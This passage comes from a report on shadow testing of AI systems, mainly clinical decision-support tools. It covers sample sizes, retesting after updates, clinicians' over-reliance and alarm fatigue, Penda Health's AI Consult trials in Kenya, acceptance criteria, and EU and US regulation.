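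Here *m* is the average number of cases per patient, and *ρ* is the correlation between cases from the same patient. If *ρ* is 0, every case counts in full, and if it is 1, each patient counts as a single case. Even a weak correlation matters when each patient has many cases. With 25 cases per patient and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of cases. Kaur treats the formula as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for the final figures.

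Cases from one shift can cluster in the same way, because they share staff and any fault in the data feed. In the Michigan test of an infection model, most of the hospital stays with large score errors included days when the live feed had failed.

Testers also have to say what they are counting. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, for which testers drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and found a harmful response to 4 of the prompts. The report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which is the rate users would experience.

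Patients, staff and illnesses change during the year, so clean cases from summer are weak evidence about winter. Dividing the sample by season leaves fewer cases in each part, which makes rare problems easier to miss. *Reactogenicity of an Inactivated, Split-Virion Quadrivalent Influenza Vaccine in Infants and Children* shows the size of this effect in a vaccine trial. With 600 children per season, the trial had a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 in 100. The chance fell to 95.1% in a group of 300 and to 63.4% in a single vaccine batch of 100.

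The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug safety. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 for a group that makes up 2% of cases, testers would need 150,000 cases in all, or a way to collect more from that group, such as adding a maternity hospital. If they can do neither, they can't rule out that rate for the group. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that an overall figure is not automatically a substitute for the group's own.

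Reviewers who miss unsafe suggestions make a system look safer than it is. If they recognise 80% of them, a true rate of 1 in 800 looks like 1 in 1,000. Testers can estimate the share that reviewers miss by mixing known unsafe suggestions into the cases under review. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, recommends testing human overseers with planted errors at a realistic workload. That makes sense for reviewers too, since someone who reads 20 cases in a morning will probably catch a larger share of unsafe suggestions than someone who reads 200.

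These losses roughly multiply. Together, the repeated cases, the update and the missed harms in the table would reduce 3,000 clean cases to about 420, enough to rule out only a harm rate above 1 in 140.

### Waiting a year for the outcome

Some shadow tests take a long time because the predicted outcome can take months to appear. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts which tenants facing eviction will use homelessness services within 12 months. The team chose 12 months so that the follow-up would always include a winter, when homeless people are more likely to go to a shelter and so appear in the county's records. In the homelessness test, the model's list of 100 people was ready on 1 September 2022, but the team had to follow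 them until August 2023.

Of the 100 people, 22 used homelessness services, close to the 20% the team had found on stored data. Only about 2% of all tenants facing eviction use these services. With a list of 100, the true share could plausibly be between 14% and 31%, but even 14% is seven times the usual rate.

The county's existing process considers people who apply for help, in the order they joined the waiting list. It gave rental assistance to 12 of the 100, of whom 4 still used homelessness services. It missed another 17 who never asked for help and became homeless within the year. The last of the 22 had evidently asked for help but not received it. If the assistance kept any of the other 8 recipients housed, the figure of 22 understates how many of the 100 were at risk.

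Fixing the list in advance also prevented a mistake the team had found in its stored data. In that data, having a person's real age on file helped predict homelessness, because services had recorded the ages of people who came to them later. The list was made in September 2022, so it couldn't draw on records from 2023.

A longer wait would probably have changed the result only modestly. Vajiac and colleagues also looked at the 100 people the model would have chosen in May 2019. Of these, 25 had used homelessness services within one year and 32 within four years.

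However, the total of 22 hides how poorly the model finds people who become homeless for the first time. On stored data, it found only 4% of them, compared with 55% of the people who had been homeless before and became homeless again. First-timers make up about half of the people who become homeless, so a test needs enough of them to report a separate result.

When results take a year, the model they apply to is a year old by the time they arrive. Testers can get more results in less time by starting a new list every month. Twelve monthly lists would be complete after 23 months, while running them one after another would take 12 years. The same people would appear on several lists, though, so the 12 lists would provide fewer than 1,200 independent cases.

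### What carries over after an update?

On the strictest view, no shadow-test results carry over when the model changes. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), which covers medical AI, advises developers to treat any modification as a new version of the model and validate it again. If that meant a full new shadow test each time, a system that changes often might never finish one. At 20 suggestions a day, a 3,000-case test takes 150 days. With an update every 60 days, no version would get past 1,200 cases, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 400 or higher.

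Most of the recent proposals match the amount of retesting to the change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns AI that controls machines, suggests targeted tests after minor changes. Changes to the core behaviour or the hazards involved may require a new evaluation of the whole system. Reynolds would keep the parts of the test that the update doesn't affect. A hospital that replaces its sepsis model, for example, can keep its definition of sepsis, its rules for including patients and its scoring method. But it needs new evidence about the alarms, so the count of clean cases restarts at zero.

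Srivastava proposes that testers record which components each piece of evidence depends on, and how heavily. If the evidence depends critically on a component, a person checks whether it still holds after a small patch to that component. Testers repeat the test after a minor change, and a major change invalidates the evidence. The response is milder for components the evidence depends on less. Nobody has yet tested whether this scheme leads to better decisions. It also doesn't track when small patches add up to a large change, so Srivastava advises organisations to set their own limit on the total.

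Testers can also compare the new version with the old one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends such comparisons for systems that change continually, with dated results that people can trace to earlier versions. Testers can run both versions on the same live data. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, shows that reviewers then need to check only the cases on which the versions disagree. When both give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the new version's error rate can exceed the old one's by at most the share of cases on which they disagree.

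For example, if the old version gives unsafe suggestions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, and the versions disagree in fewer than 1 in 2,000, the new version gives them in fewer than 1.5 in 1,000. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90%. In Balachandran's replays of past data, 56% of the harmless updates passed without anyone checking any cases. When the method did need checks, it typically needed 327, compared with 2,906 for a random sample of all cases.

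Agreement was weak evidence in the Nous test because nobody knew how many harmful calls both filters had let through. Here, the testers have already measured the old version's errors, including any that the new version shares. But that measurement must still be valid, and it may not be if the patients have changed.

The method works for alarms and fixed choices, but its guarantees don't cover free text that a person has to judge. Two versions of a language model will rarely word their advice the same way. Testers could compare the drug and dose that each version recommends, but they would have to review the rest of the advice again.

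Small increases in the error rate can add up over many updates. Ten updates that each add 0.1 percentage points raise it by a full point, even if each version looks acceptable compared with the one before. To catch this, testers can also compare each new version with the last fully tested one.

Bad updates can also pass by luck. If each has a 5% chance of passing, a team that tries 20 bad updates has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) deals with this by dividing a fixed allowance for errors among all attempts, including those that fail. Its procedure also freezes each new version before generating the simulated data used to test it.

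All these methods require testers to know when the system has changed, but a company that supplies a language model over the internet may change it without notice. If the supplier won't freeze a version or explain what has changed, Reynolds recommends allowing only a narrower or conditional use. Some models may change too fast for the intended use to be practical.

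## What can a hidden test not show about people?

A hidden test measures a system's outputs but can't show how people would respond to them, because nobody sees the advice. Whether bad advice harms anyone also depends on whether people notice it, believe it and act on it. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) divides the route to patient harm into five stages: a weakness in the data or design, the system's behaviour, the response of staff, the resulting change in care, and the harm itself. It places the hidden test at the second stage and proposes separate measures for the third, such as how often staff follow wrong advice and how long they spend checking it.

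Suppose experts judge 5% of a system's hidden suggestions unsafe. If users reject 90% of these, unsafe advice will affect the care of 0.5% of patients, and if users follow them all, it will affect 5%. An accurate system will also do little good if users ignore most of its good advice. Even correct advice can cause harm, for instance by producing more referrals than a clinic can handle.

### Over-reliance

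People over-rely on a system when they follow advice they should have rejected. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this in 2025 on 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six.

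The first group averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. Only about 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The averages include physicians who never read the wrong advice and the three cases without errors, so when physicians did read the errors, their scores probably fell by more than the averages show.

Wrong advice is harder to reject when it seems to have evidence behind it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin disease. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned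 23 right ones.

In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the sources supported the model's answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own answer in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the model's answer persuasive may have read the sources generously. Still, reviewers of a shadow test could count how many wrong answers come with a convincing source, since users may be especially likely to follow those answers.

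Over-reliance does less damage when the system is rarely wrong. In a trial of software for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that accuracy fell after AI advice in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). In 12 of these, the pathologist had adopted a wrong AI prediction. But the software was wrong only 120 times, so pathologists adopted about one in ten of its errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had a worse result. Experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. They changed their answer to match the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those changes were from right to wrong. A shadow test can measure how often a system is wrong, but testers need real users to find out how many of its errors people adopt.

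Recommendations can also change the kind of errors people make. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of words shared a given theme. Those who saw AI recommendations accepted the theme on weaker evidence than those who worked alone, although overall accuracy was about the same. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so doctors may behave differently. If doctors respond the same way, those who see the advice may order more needless treatments and miss fewer real illnesses. A shadow log would not show this change because the doctors' decisions in it are made without the advice.

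### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue sets in when people receive so many alarms, or so many useless ones, that they stop responding. A shadow test can count the alarms but can't show how many of them people will tolerate. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, a study of alerts without AI, 81% of the physicians surveyed felt overwhelmed by the number of alerts, and 55% admitted dismissing them unread. The researchers then removed two types of alert, about 13,000 alerts a month, and found no significant change in prescribing. Either the physicians had been ignoring these alerts or the alerts had contained little they needed to know.

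Fatigue can also make staff miss important alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 found mainly negative effects. Staff in some studies ignored alarms that could have signalled deterioration, and staff in others switched the alarms off.

The timing of alarms matters as well as their number. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for some other purpose. Korom and colleagues describe similar trouble with timing when Penda Health in Nairobi designed AI Consult. Penda first considered checking the clinician's plan when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan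 to the patient and found it awkward to take back. An early version also showed nothing when the model found no problems, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added a green tick to show them they could carry on.

After the launch, Penda staff who sat in on consultations found that replies arrived too slowly, partly because so many clinicians were using the system at once. A full-scale shadow test could have revealed this if its log had recorded response times. The other two problems were discovered only because clinicians tried the tool.

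### Which advice did clinicians follow in Kenya?

Selective uptake means that people follow some of a system's advice and ignore the rest. It makes a system more dangerous if people tend to follow the bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined uptake in Penda's 16 clinics from July to September 2024. In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians clicked a button to get advice from GPT-4o about the current patient, and they did so in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations, comparing the clinician's notes before the advice, the advice and the final notes.

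The clinicians' own notes raised a safety concern in 547 of the visits (37%). The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%). The reviewers rated this advice as a major concern in 37 visits and a minor one in 78. Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 visits and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48.

The advice also helped clinicians fully remove a risk from their own plans in 67 visits and partly remove one in 51. (The paper's abstract counts the risk as fully removed in all 118 visits, but its detailed results don't support this.) In another 362 visits, clinicians kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model. Penda's quality team checked the follow-up records and incident reports of patients about whom the model had given harmful advice, and found no resulting adverse outcomes.

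A shadow test could have produced only some of these figures:

| Finding | Could a shadow test have produced it? |
|---|---|
| 547 visits with a safety concern in the clinician's notes | Yes, from the notes alone |
| 115 visits with harmful advice, 37 of them major concerns | Yes, if experts graded the hidden advice |
| 67 visits in which clinicians wholly or partly adopted harmful advice | No |
| 118 visits in which the advice wholly or partly removed a risk | No |
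| 362 visits in which clinicians did not follow helpful advice | No, only that the advice was helpful |
| No adverse outcomes from harmful advice | No, because nobody can follow hidden advice |

Even the rate of harmful advice might have differed in a shadow test. Clinicians chose when to ask for advice and may have asked more often about difficult cases, whereas a hidden system would usually run on every visit.

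The tool looks better when judged by its advice alone than by its results in use. It gave helpful guidance about an existing risk in about 480 visits and harmful advice in 115, a ratio of about four to one. But the guidance reduced a risk in only 118 of those visits, and harmful advice entered the final notes in 67, a ratio of less than two to one.

Clinicians took up 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice, according to the paper's calculations. Some of this gap may come from their reluctance to revise their notes, so it doesn't necessarily mean that they found bad advice more persuasive. They made no changes in response to the model in 62% of visits. In a later audit of the major concerns, most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changed nothing could then count as having adopted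 the harmful advice, whereas following helpful advice usually meant changing the plan.

The review had no comparison group of visits without the tool, and one reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns. The lack of adverse outcomes is only mildly reassuring because, by the rule of three, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 4.5% if none of 67 patients came to harm.

### What a hidden comparison group adds

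In early 2025, the new version of AI Consult automatically checked every visit, but Penda hid its alerts from about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. The system logged alerts for both groups in the same clinics and weeks, so comparing the groups shows what changes when clinicians can see the alerts. Neither an ordinary shadow test nor a launch in which everyone sees the alerts allows this comparison.

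Korom and colleagues tracked the share of visits that clinicians left "in red", meaning that the model's last rating of some part of the visit was red. At first, the rate was 35% to 40% both when clinicians saw the alerts and when the alerts were hidden, so the visible alerts were changing very little. Without the hidden group, Penda could not easily have known whether clinicians were ignoring the alerts or had already dealt with many of the problems.

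Penda then sped up the replies, arranged coaching by colleagues and showed clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% in the hidden group. Independent physicians, who didn't know which group a visit came from, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the visible group during this period. In the first month, treatment errors had been only about 4% lower, a difference that could have been chance.

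The comparison also suggests that clinicians learned from the alerts. The share of visits with at least one part that the model first rated red fell from 45% to 35% in the visible group but stayed at 45% to 50% in the hidden group. A shadow test can therefore overestimate how many alarms people will receive once they have used a system for a while.

Some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Clinicians who saw the alerts wrote longer notes, and both the tool and the independent physicians judged the visits from the notes. But one clinician reported that the better notes had influenced colleagues who didn't have the tool, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it was. The alerts also took time, with a median of 16.4 minutes per visit in the visible group and 13.0 in the hidden group.

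### Did the patients do better?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in the same 16 clinics that tested whether better decisions benefit patients. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, the non-physician clinicians who run most consultations at Penda, to work with or without AI Consult. They randomised clinicians rather than patients, a design called a cluster-randomised trial, because a clinician who learns something from the tool can't set it aside for the next patient. The tool was switched off for the control group rather than running hidden, so there is no record of the alerts those clinicians would have received.

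The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians reviewed each reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). The raw and adjusted results may point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the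 control group.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit, and it could also have missed rare harms. According to later calculations, detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up without treatment. For these patients, better decisions may have little effect on outcomes. The expert panel did rate diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often in the AI group.

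Clinicians often did not follow the advice fully, which may also have limited the benefit. Of the 1,000 pieces of red-alert advice that the panel graded, clinicians followed 195 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, although the panel considered 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda's earlier results had improved after coaching and feedback. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in its control group had probably spent weeks learning from the alerts, which would make the groups more alike.

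### Using shadow findings in the first supervised use

A shadow test can't measure how often people would follow the system's advice, but its log contains real cases in which the system was wrong. To prepare for the first supervised use, testers can anonymize these cases, mix them with cases in which the system was right, and replay them to future users in a simulation. As in the trial with planted errors, one group would see the wrong advice while another saw correct advice or none on the same case. The difference between the groups would show how often the wrong advice misleads people.

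Suppose a system ignores poor kidney function in 2% of its logged dose suggestions, and a quarter of users in a simulation accept these doses. About 0.5% of dose suggestions would then lead to a wrong dose. The real figure could well be higher, because people in a simulation expect to be tested. In the trial with planted errors, half the cases in one group contained an error, and a doctor who meets one error a month will probably be less alert. Testers should therefore include long runs of correct advice in the simulation.

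*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* recommends simulations as a safe way to test how clinicians and AI interact before real use. Its study gave 20 radiology trainees written cases of possible breast cancer. More training seemed to protect them strongly against misleading advice, but the result is tentative because the group was so small. If it holds, a simulation that tests only senior staff will underestimate how often junior staff are misled.

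Written cases also leave out the timing of a real consultation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient. Advice at that stage may influence the questions a doctor asks, while later advice can only change the conclusion. Testers should therefore present replayed advice at the point in the work when users would receive it.

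Trainers can also use the log to decide what to warn users about. General training did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan, but more specific warnings may help. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training reviewed six cases, three of which included wrong advice. One group also saw the AI's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of each recommendation based on the judgements of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial tested the two additions together, so it's not clear which helped. A shadow test can provide more practical warnings, such as that the system misses allergies recorded only in free-text notes. Neither trial tested warnings like this, so trainers should check in the simulation that they work.

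When supervised use begins, reviewers can search each day's log for the known kinds of error and check whether users caught them. If users caught 90% of wrong doses in the simulation but catch only 60% on the ward, the team should pause and find out why. Reviewers shouldn't plant errors in advice about real patients, because someone might follow it. They can keep the advice hidden from part of the staff, as Penda did, and compare the two groups to see whether visible advice improves decisions overall.

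### The cost of waiting

A long hidden phase can withhold help from patients who need it. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits AI Consult with helping her detect an infant's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. She would not have had the tool's help if it had been running in shadow mode.

Korom and colleagues estimate that showing the alerts at all 400,000 of Penda's yearly visits would prevent about 22,000 diagnostic errors and 29,000 treatment errors. At that rate, each month of delay would allow about 1,800 diagnostic and 2,400 treatment errors that the tool could have prevented. Staff also filed five patient safety reports about the hidden group during the study. In three of them, the tool had produced red alerts that might have prevented the mistake if the clinician had seen and followed them. One concerned a young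 adult with chest pain who died.

These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. In nearly half the hidden group's visits, the first rating was red for some part of the visit, so red alerts would have come before many bad outcomes by chance. But the young adult's alerts recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs, which makes pure coincidence less likely in that case.

An earlier launch also doesn't guarantee an earlier benefit. In the first weeks, when red alerts didn't always appear properly, an infant with low oxygen died in the group with visible alerts. The tool had repeatedly advised giving oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts. Penda also learned from the comparison with the hidden group that clinicians were leaving many problems uncorrected, so it started the coaching.

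A longer hidden test doesn't always settle doubts about safety, either. Penda's team had audited 100 cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. At the 7.8% rate from the later review, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably used different standards. Independent reviewers would have done more to resolve the disagreement than extra months of logging.

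Testers can reduce the harm from waiting by showing the advice to some staff as soon as the hidden results are good enough, while keeping it hidden from the others until a fixed date. A rule for warning doctors about confirmed dangers also helps, but it works better for a hospital patient than for someone who leaves a clinic after 13 minutes. The case against further delay is strongest when testers are mainly still unsure how people will respond to the advice, because more months in shadow mode can't resolve that.

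## Who decides that people may use the system, and on what evidence?

When more months in shadow mode would add little useful evidence, somebody has to decide whether to switch the system on. The decision is easier to defend if the testers wrote down in advance what results the system had to reach. Without such acceptance criteria, supporters and critics can usually each find a figure that suits them. After the Philadelphia trial, supporters of P-WIN could point to the 73% of events it caught, and critics to the 4% of its alarms that were true.

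For a system that raises alarms, the criteria should include a maximum number of alarms, a minimum predictive value and a minimum sensitivity. They also have to define what counts as an event. The Toronto clinicians' limit of two false alarms for each true one means a predictive value of at least about 33%. In its silent months, CHARTwatch fell just short of that under the broad definition of an event (31%) and far short under the narrow one (17%).

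### Six alarms a day or two

Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, propose a system that would raise an alarm when an intensive care patient's notes are more reassuring than the patient's measurements. Before anyone trains the model, they would agree with the clinical team on an alarm budget, which limits the number of alarms. In their example, a 20-bed unit scores each patient six times a day. If 5% of those 120 scores set off an alarm, staff get six alarms a day. If only 20% of alarms are correct, about five of the six are false.

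Suppose the unit will tolerate at most two alarms a day and wants at least one in three to be right. Two out of 120 is 1.7%, so the threshold has to be high enough that no more than 1.7% of scores exceed it.

The example stops short of calculating what this limit costs in missed events, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Assume that the unit has 1.5 deteriorations a day and that each correct alarm catches a different one:

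| | 5% of scores set off an alarm | 1.7% of scores set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 6 | 2 |
| Predictive value | 20% | 33% |
| False alarms per year | about 1,750 | about 490 |
| Deteriorations caught per year | about 440 | about 240 |
| Share of deteriorations caught | 80% | 44% |

The stricter limit produces about 1,260 fewer false alarms a year but misses about 200 more deteriorations, or one for every six or seven false alarms avoided. It is a poor choice if answering an alarm means a nurse looks at the patient for two minutes, but it may be a good one if every alarm calls a team away from other patients, or if staff who get six alarms a day stop answering them.

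The criteria also constrain one another:

share of events caught = alarms per day × predictive value ÷ events per day

With two alarms and 1.5 events a day, catching 80% of the events would require a predictive value of 60%. A committee that sets its three limits separately can easily demand far more than it intended. P-WIN raised roughly 4 to 8 alarms a day for every 20 patients, so it would fail both limits in the example by a wide margin. Yet it caught about three times as many events as the staff's own huddles.

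The unit should also say whether two a day is an average or a maximum. If alarms come at random and average two a day, about one day in 19 will have five or more.

Martin-Loeches and Cai stress that their numbers are only illustrations and that each unit should set its own with the people who will receive the alarms. Those people know how many interruptions they can handle. But a low limit on alarms can harm patients by causing missed events, so someone responsible for their safety, such as the hospital's medical director, should also see the estimate of missed events and agree to the limit. If no limit satisfies both, the hospital needs more staff to answer alarms or a better system. The developer can calculate the number of alarms and missed events at each threshold but shouldn't choose the threshold.

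### Criteria that a total can hide

A correct alarm can still come too late to be useful. Martin-Loeches and Cai would therefore let a system leave its silent trial only if it stays within the alarm budget and its alarms come earlier than staff's own calls for help. Their system would also withhold an alarm when its estimates are too uncertain, for instance because the notes are sparse or contradictory. Such a system could stay within its budget by withholding alarms for difficult patients, so they want testers to report how often it withholds alarms because of uncertainty and how many of those patients deteriorate.

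For a system that proposes actions, it makes more sense to require that every dangerous suggestion found in testing be resolved than to require that none occur. The stricter rule would reward short tests, since a longer test is more likely to find a dangerous suggestion. To resolve one, the testers must either find the cause and show on new cases that the repair works, or exclude that kind of case from the system's use. They also need a ceiling on the rate of unsafe suggestions and enough cases to test it because, by the rule of three, the true rate could still be fairly high after a short test with no unsafe suggestions.

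The criteria should state how to treat uncertainty. If the minimum sensitivity were 70%, P-WIN's 73% would pass. But that estimate is based on 99 events, so the true figure could plausibly be between 64% and 81%. A strict hospital would require the lower end of that range to meet the minimum, which would take a longer test or a better system.

Results for subgroups are harder to interpret, because a system can do poorly in a small group by chance. If a system truly catches 80% of events in each of ten groups and is tested on 20 events per group, there is about a 60% chance that it will catch fewer than 70% in at least one group. Rejecting the system for one such result would be too harsh, but ignoring the result could leave a group of patients with a system that doesn't work for them. The testers could instead collect more cases from that group and keep its alarms hidden in the meantime.

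Many studies don't report such results. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials of every AI medical device authorised in the United States by December 2025. They found trials for 34 devices, and only nine of those trials reported results for any subgroup. Three covered race or ethnicity and none covered language. Five of the 12 trials of heart devices excluded pregnant women. A hospital will often have to find out for itself whether such a device works for its own patients.

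### Proceed, narrow, repair or abandon

A system that meets all its criteria can go into supervised use, preferably with a few people at first. If it meets the criteria only for some patients, the hospital can limit its use to those patients. For example, the next study of the Toronto kidney model will leave out children over 24 months.

If a failure has a known cause, developers should fix the system and test it again on new patients, as happened with the kidney model after its first silent trial. They should abandon the system if no threshold meets both the alarm limit and the minimum sensitivity, or if most of its alarms alert staff to things they already know. Published examples of abandoned systems are hard to find, partly because, as Abulibdeh and colleagues note, developers seldom publish negative results.

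A regulator's approval isn't enough to justify using a system on a particular ward. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was in use at hundreds of American hospitals when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. According to Martin-Loeches and Cai, it missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. It would have failed a local shadow test with almost any reasonable minimum for sensitivity.

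Somebody at the hospital therefore needs the authority to refuse use of the system. Martin-Loeches and Cai want every system to have a named clinical owner, a written statement of its intended use and an agreed procedure for suspending it. The owner should decide with the staff who will use the system, because clinicians remain accountable if they follow wrong advice and may have to explain themselves if they override a correct warning.

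### When the developer judges its own test

Developers have to take part in a shadow test, since they usually know best why the system goes wrong. It becomes a problem when they also decide which alarms were false and whether the result is good enough. In the test of Nous, the filter for AI agents, its own developer judged the disagreements.

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that the value of a medical AI start-up depends far more on regulatory clearance than on evidence that patients benefit. Of the 34 trials they found, companies sponsored 32, and 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patients' health as the main outcome. Only 12 of the devices had results posted in the trial registry. This doesn't mean that the companies misreported anything, but they chose what to measure, and a trial that measures only accuracy can't show whether a device helps patients.

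Hospitals that build their own systems have a similar conflict of interest, because the people deciding whether to approve the model may have spent years working on it and have colleagues waiting to use it. A hospital that has already paid for a product may also be reluctant to find fault with it.

Reviewers of research can also have a stake in the evidence they judge. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI that filters and ranks alerts for security analysts, and some of the studies it grades were by members of the review team. Co-authors without a conflict of interest graded those studies, and the team also reported results that excluded them. Team members wrote four of the nine studies in the top grade of evidence. Within that grade, the team ranked evidence from vendors and preprints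 below peer-reviewed tests.

Testers can take similar precautions. The developer can explain a disputed alarm, but someone else should judge it. A body that doesn't answer to the project's leaders should compare the results with the criteria, and the contract with a supplier should give the hospital the full log and the right to publish it. Project Bluebird did part of this by having a separate assessor judge its AI air traffic controllers. The assessor evidently felt free to fail them, although NATS, which trains controllers, is also a partner in the project.

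### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including risk management, logging and human oversight. Many medical AI systems are in this class because they are medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the duties for uses listed in the Act's Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. These uses include employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review, which gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products such as medical devices.

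A shadow test can help a developer prove that a system is accurate and keeps proper logs, but not that human oversight works.

The amended Act also clarifies which AI components of other products count as safety components, which affects whether they are high-risk. According to the new regulation, a system has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant solely to assist users or improve efficiency. A collision warning would probably have a safety function, and advice on saving fuel would not. Providers determine the intended purpose, so they have some influence over which rules apply to their own products.

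The EU AI Act exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions", according to the copy kept by the policy archive ETO. Under the Act's *Article 60*, the developer must submit a plan for such a test to a national authority and get it approved. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. The developer must also register the test, which may last up to six months and be extended once by another six. CHARTwatch's ten silent months would have needed the extension. Article 60 originally covered only the uses in Annex III, but a wider version that includes medical devices has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

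It is less clear whether a shadow test counts as testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose", outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The definition doesn't depend on whether anyone sees the outputs, so a hidden run on live patients seems to fit. But a developer could argue that a system built to advise people isn't being tested for its intended purpose if nobody sees its advice.

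Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* sets out the EU AI Act's rule that subjects must give informed consent before they take part in a real-world test. The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, and it is debatable whether patients participate when a hidden system reads their records. If they do, a hospital could hardly run a hidden test on every admission, and the patients who agreed might differ from those who didn't. A developer planning a shadow test in the EU would be wise to ask the authority first. Article 60 covers tests before a product goes on sale, so a hospital trying out a product already on the market would mainly have to consider other laws, such as data protection law.

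For cars and other transport products, Article 60a of the EU AI Act lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests. A state that allows them must first adopt a framework that includes an agreed test plan and notify the European Commission.

### What American regulators require

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that the older device may have had little testing, so gaps in the evidence can pass from one device to the next. In its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, recommends prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, but does not require them even for high-risk technologies.

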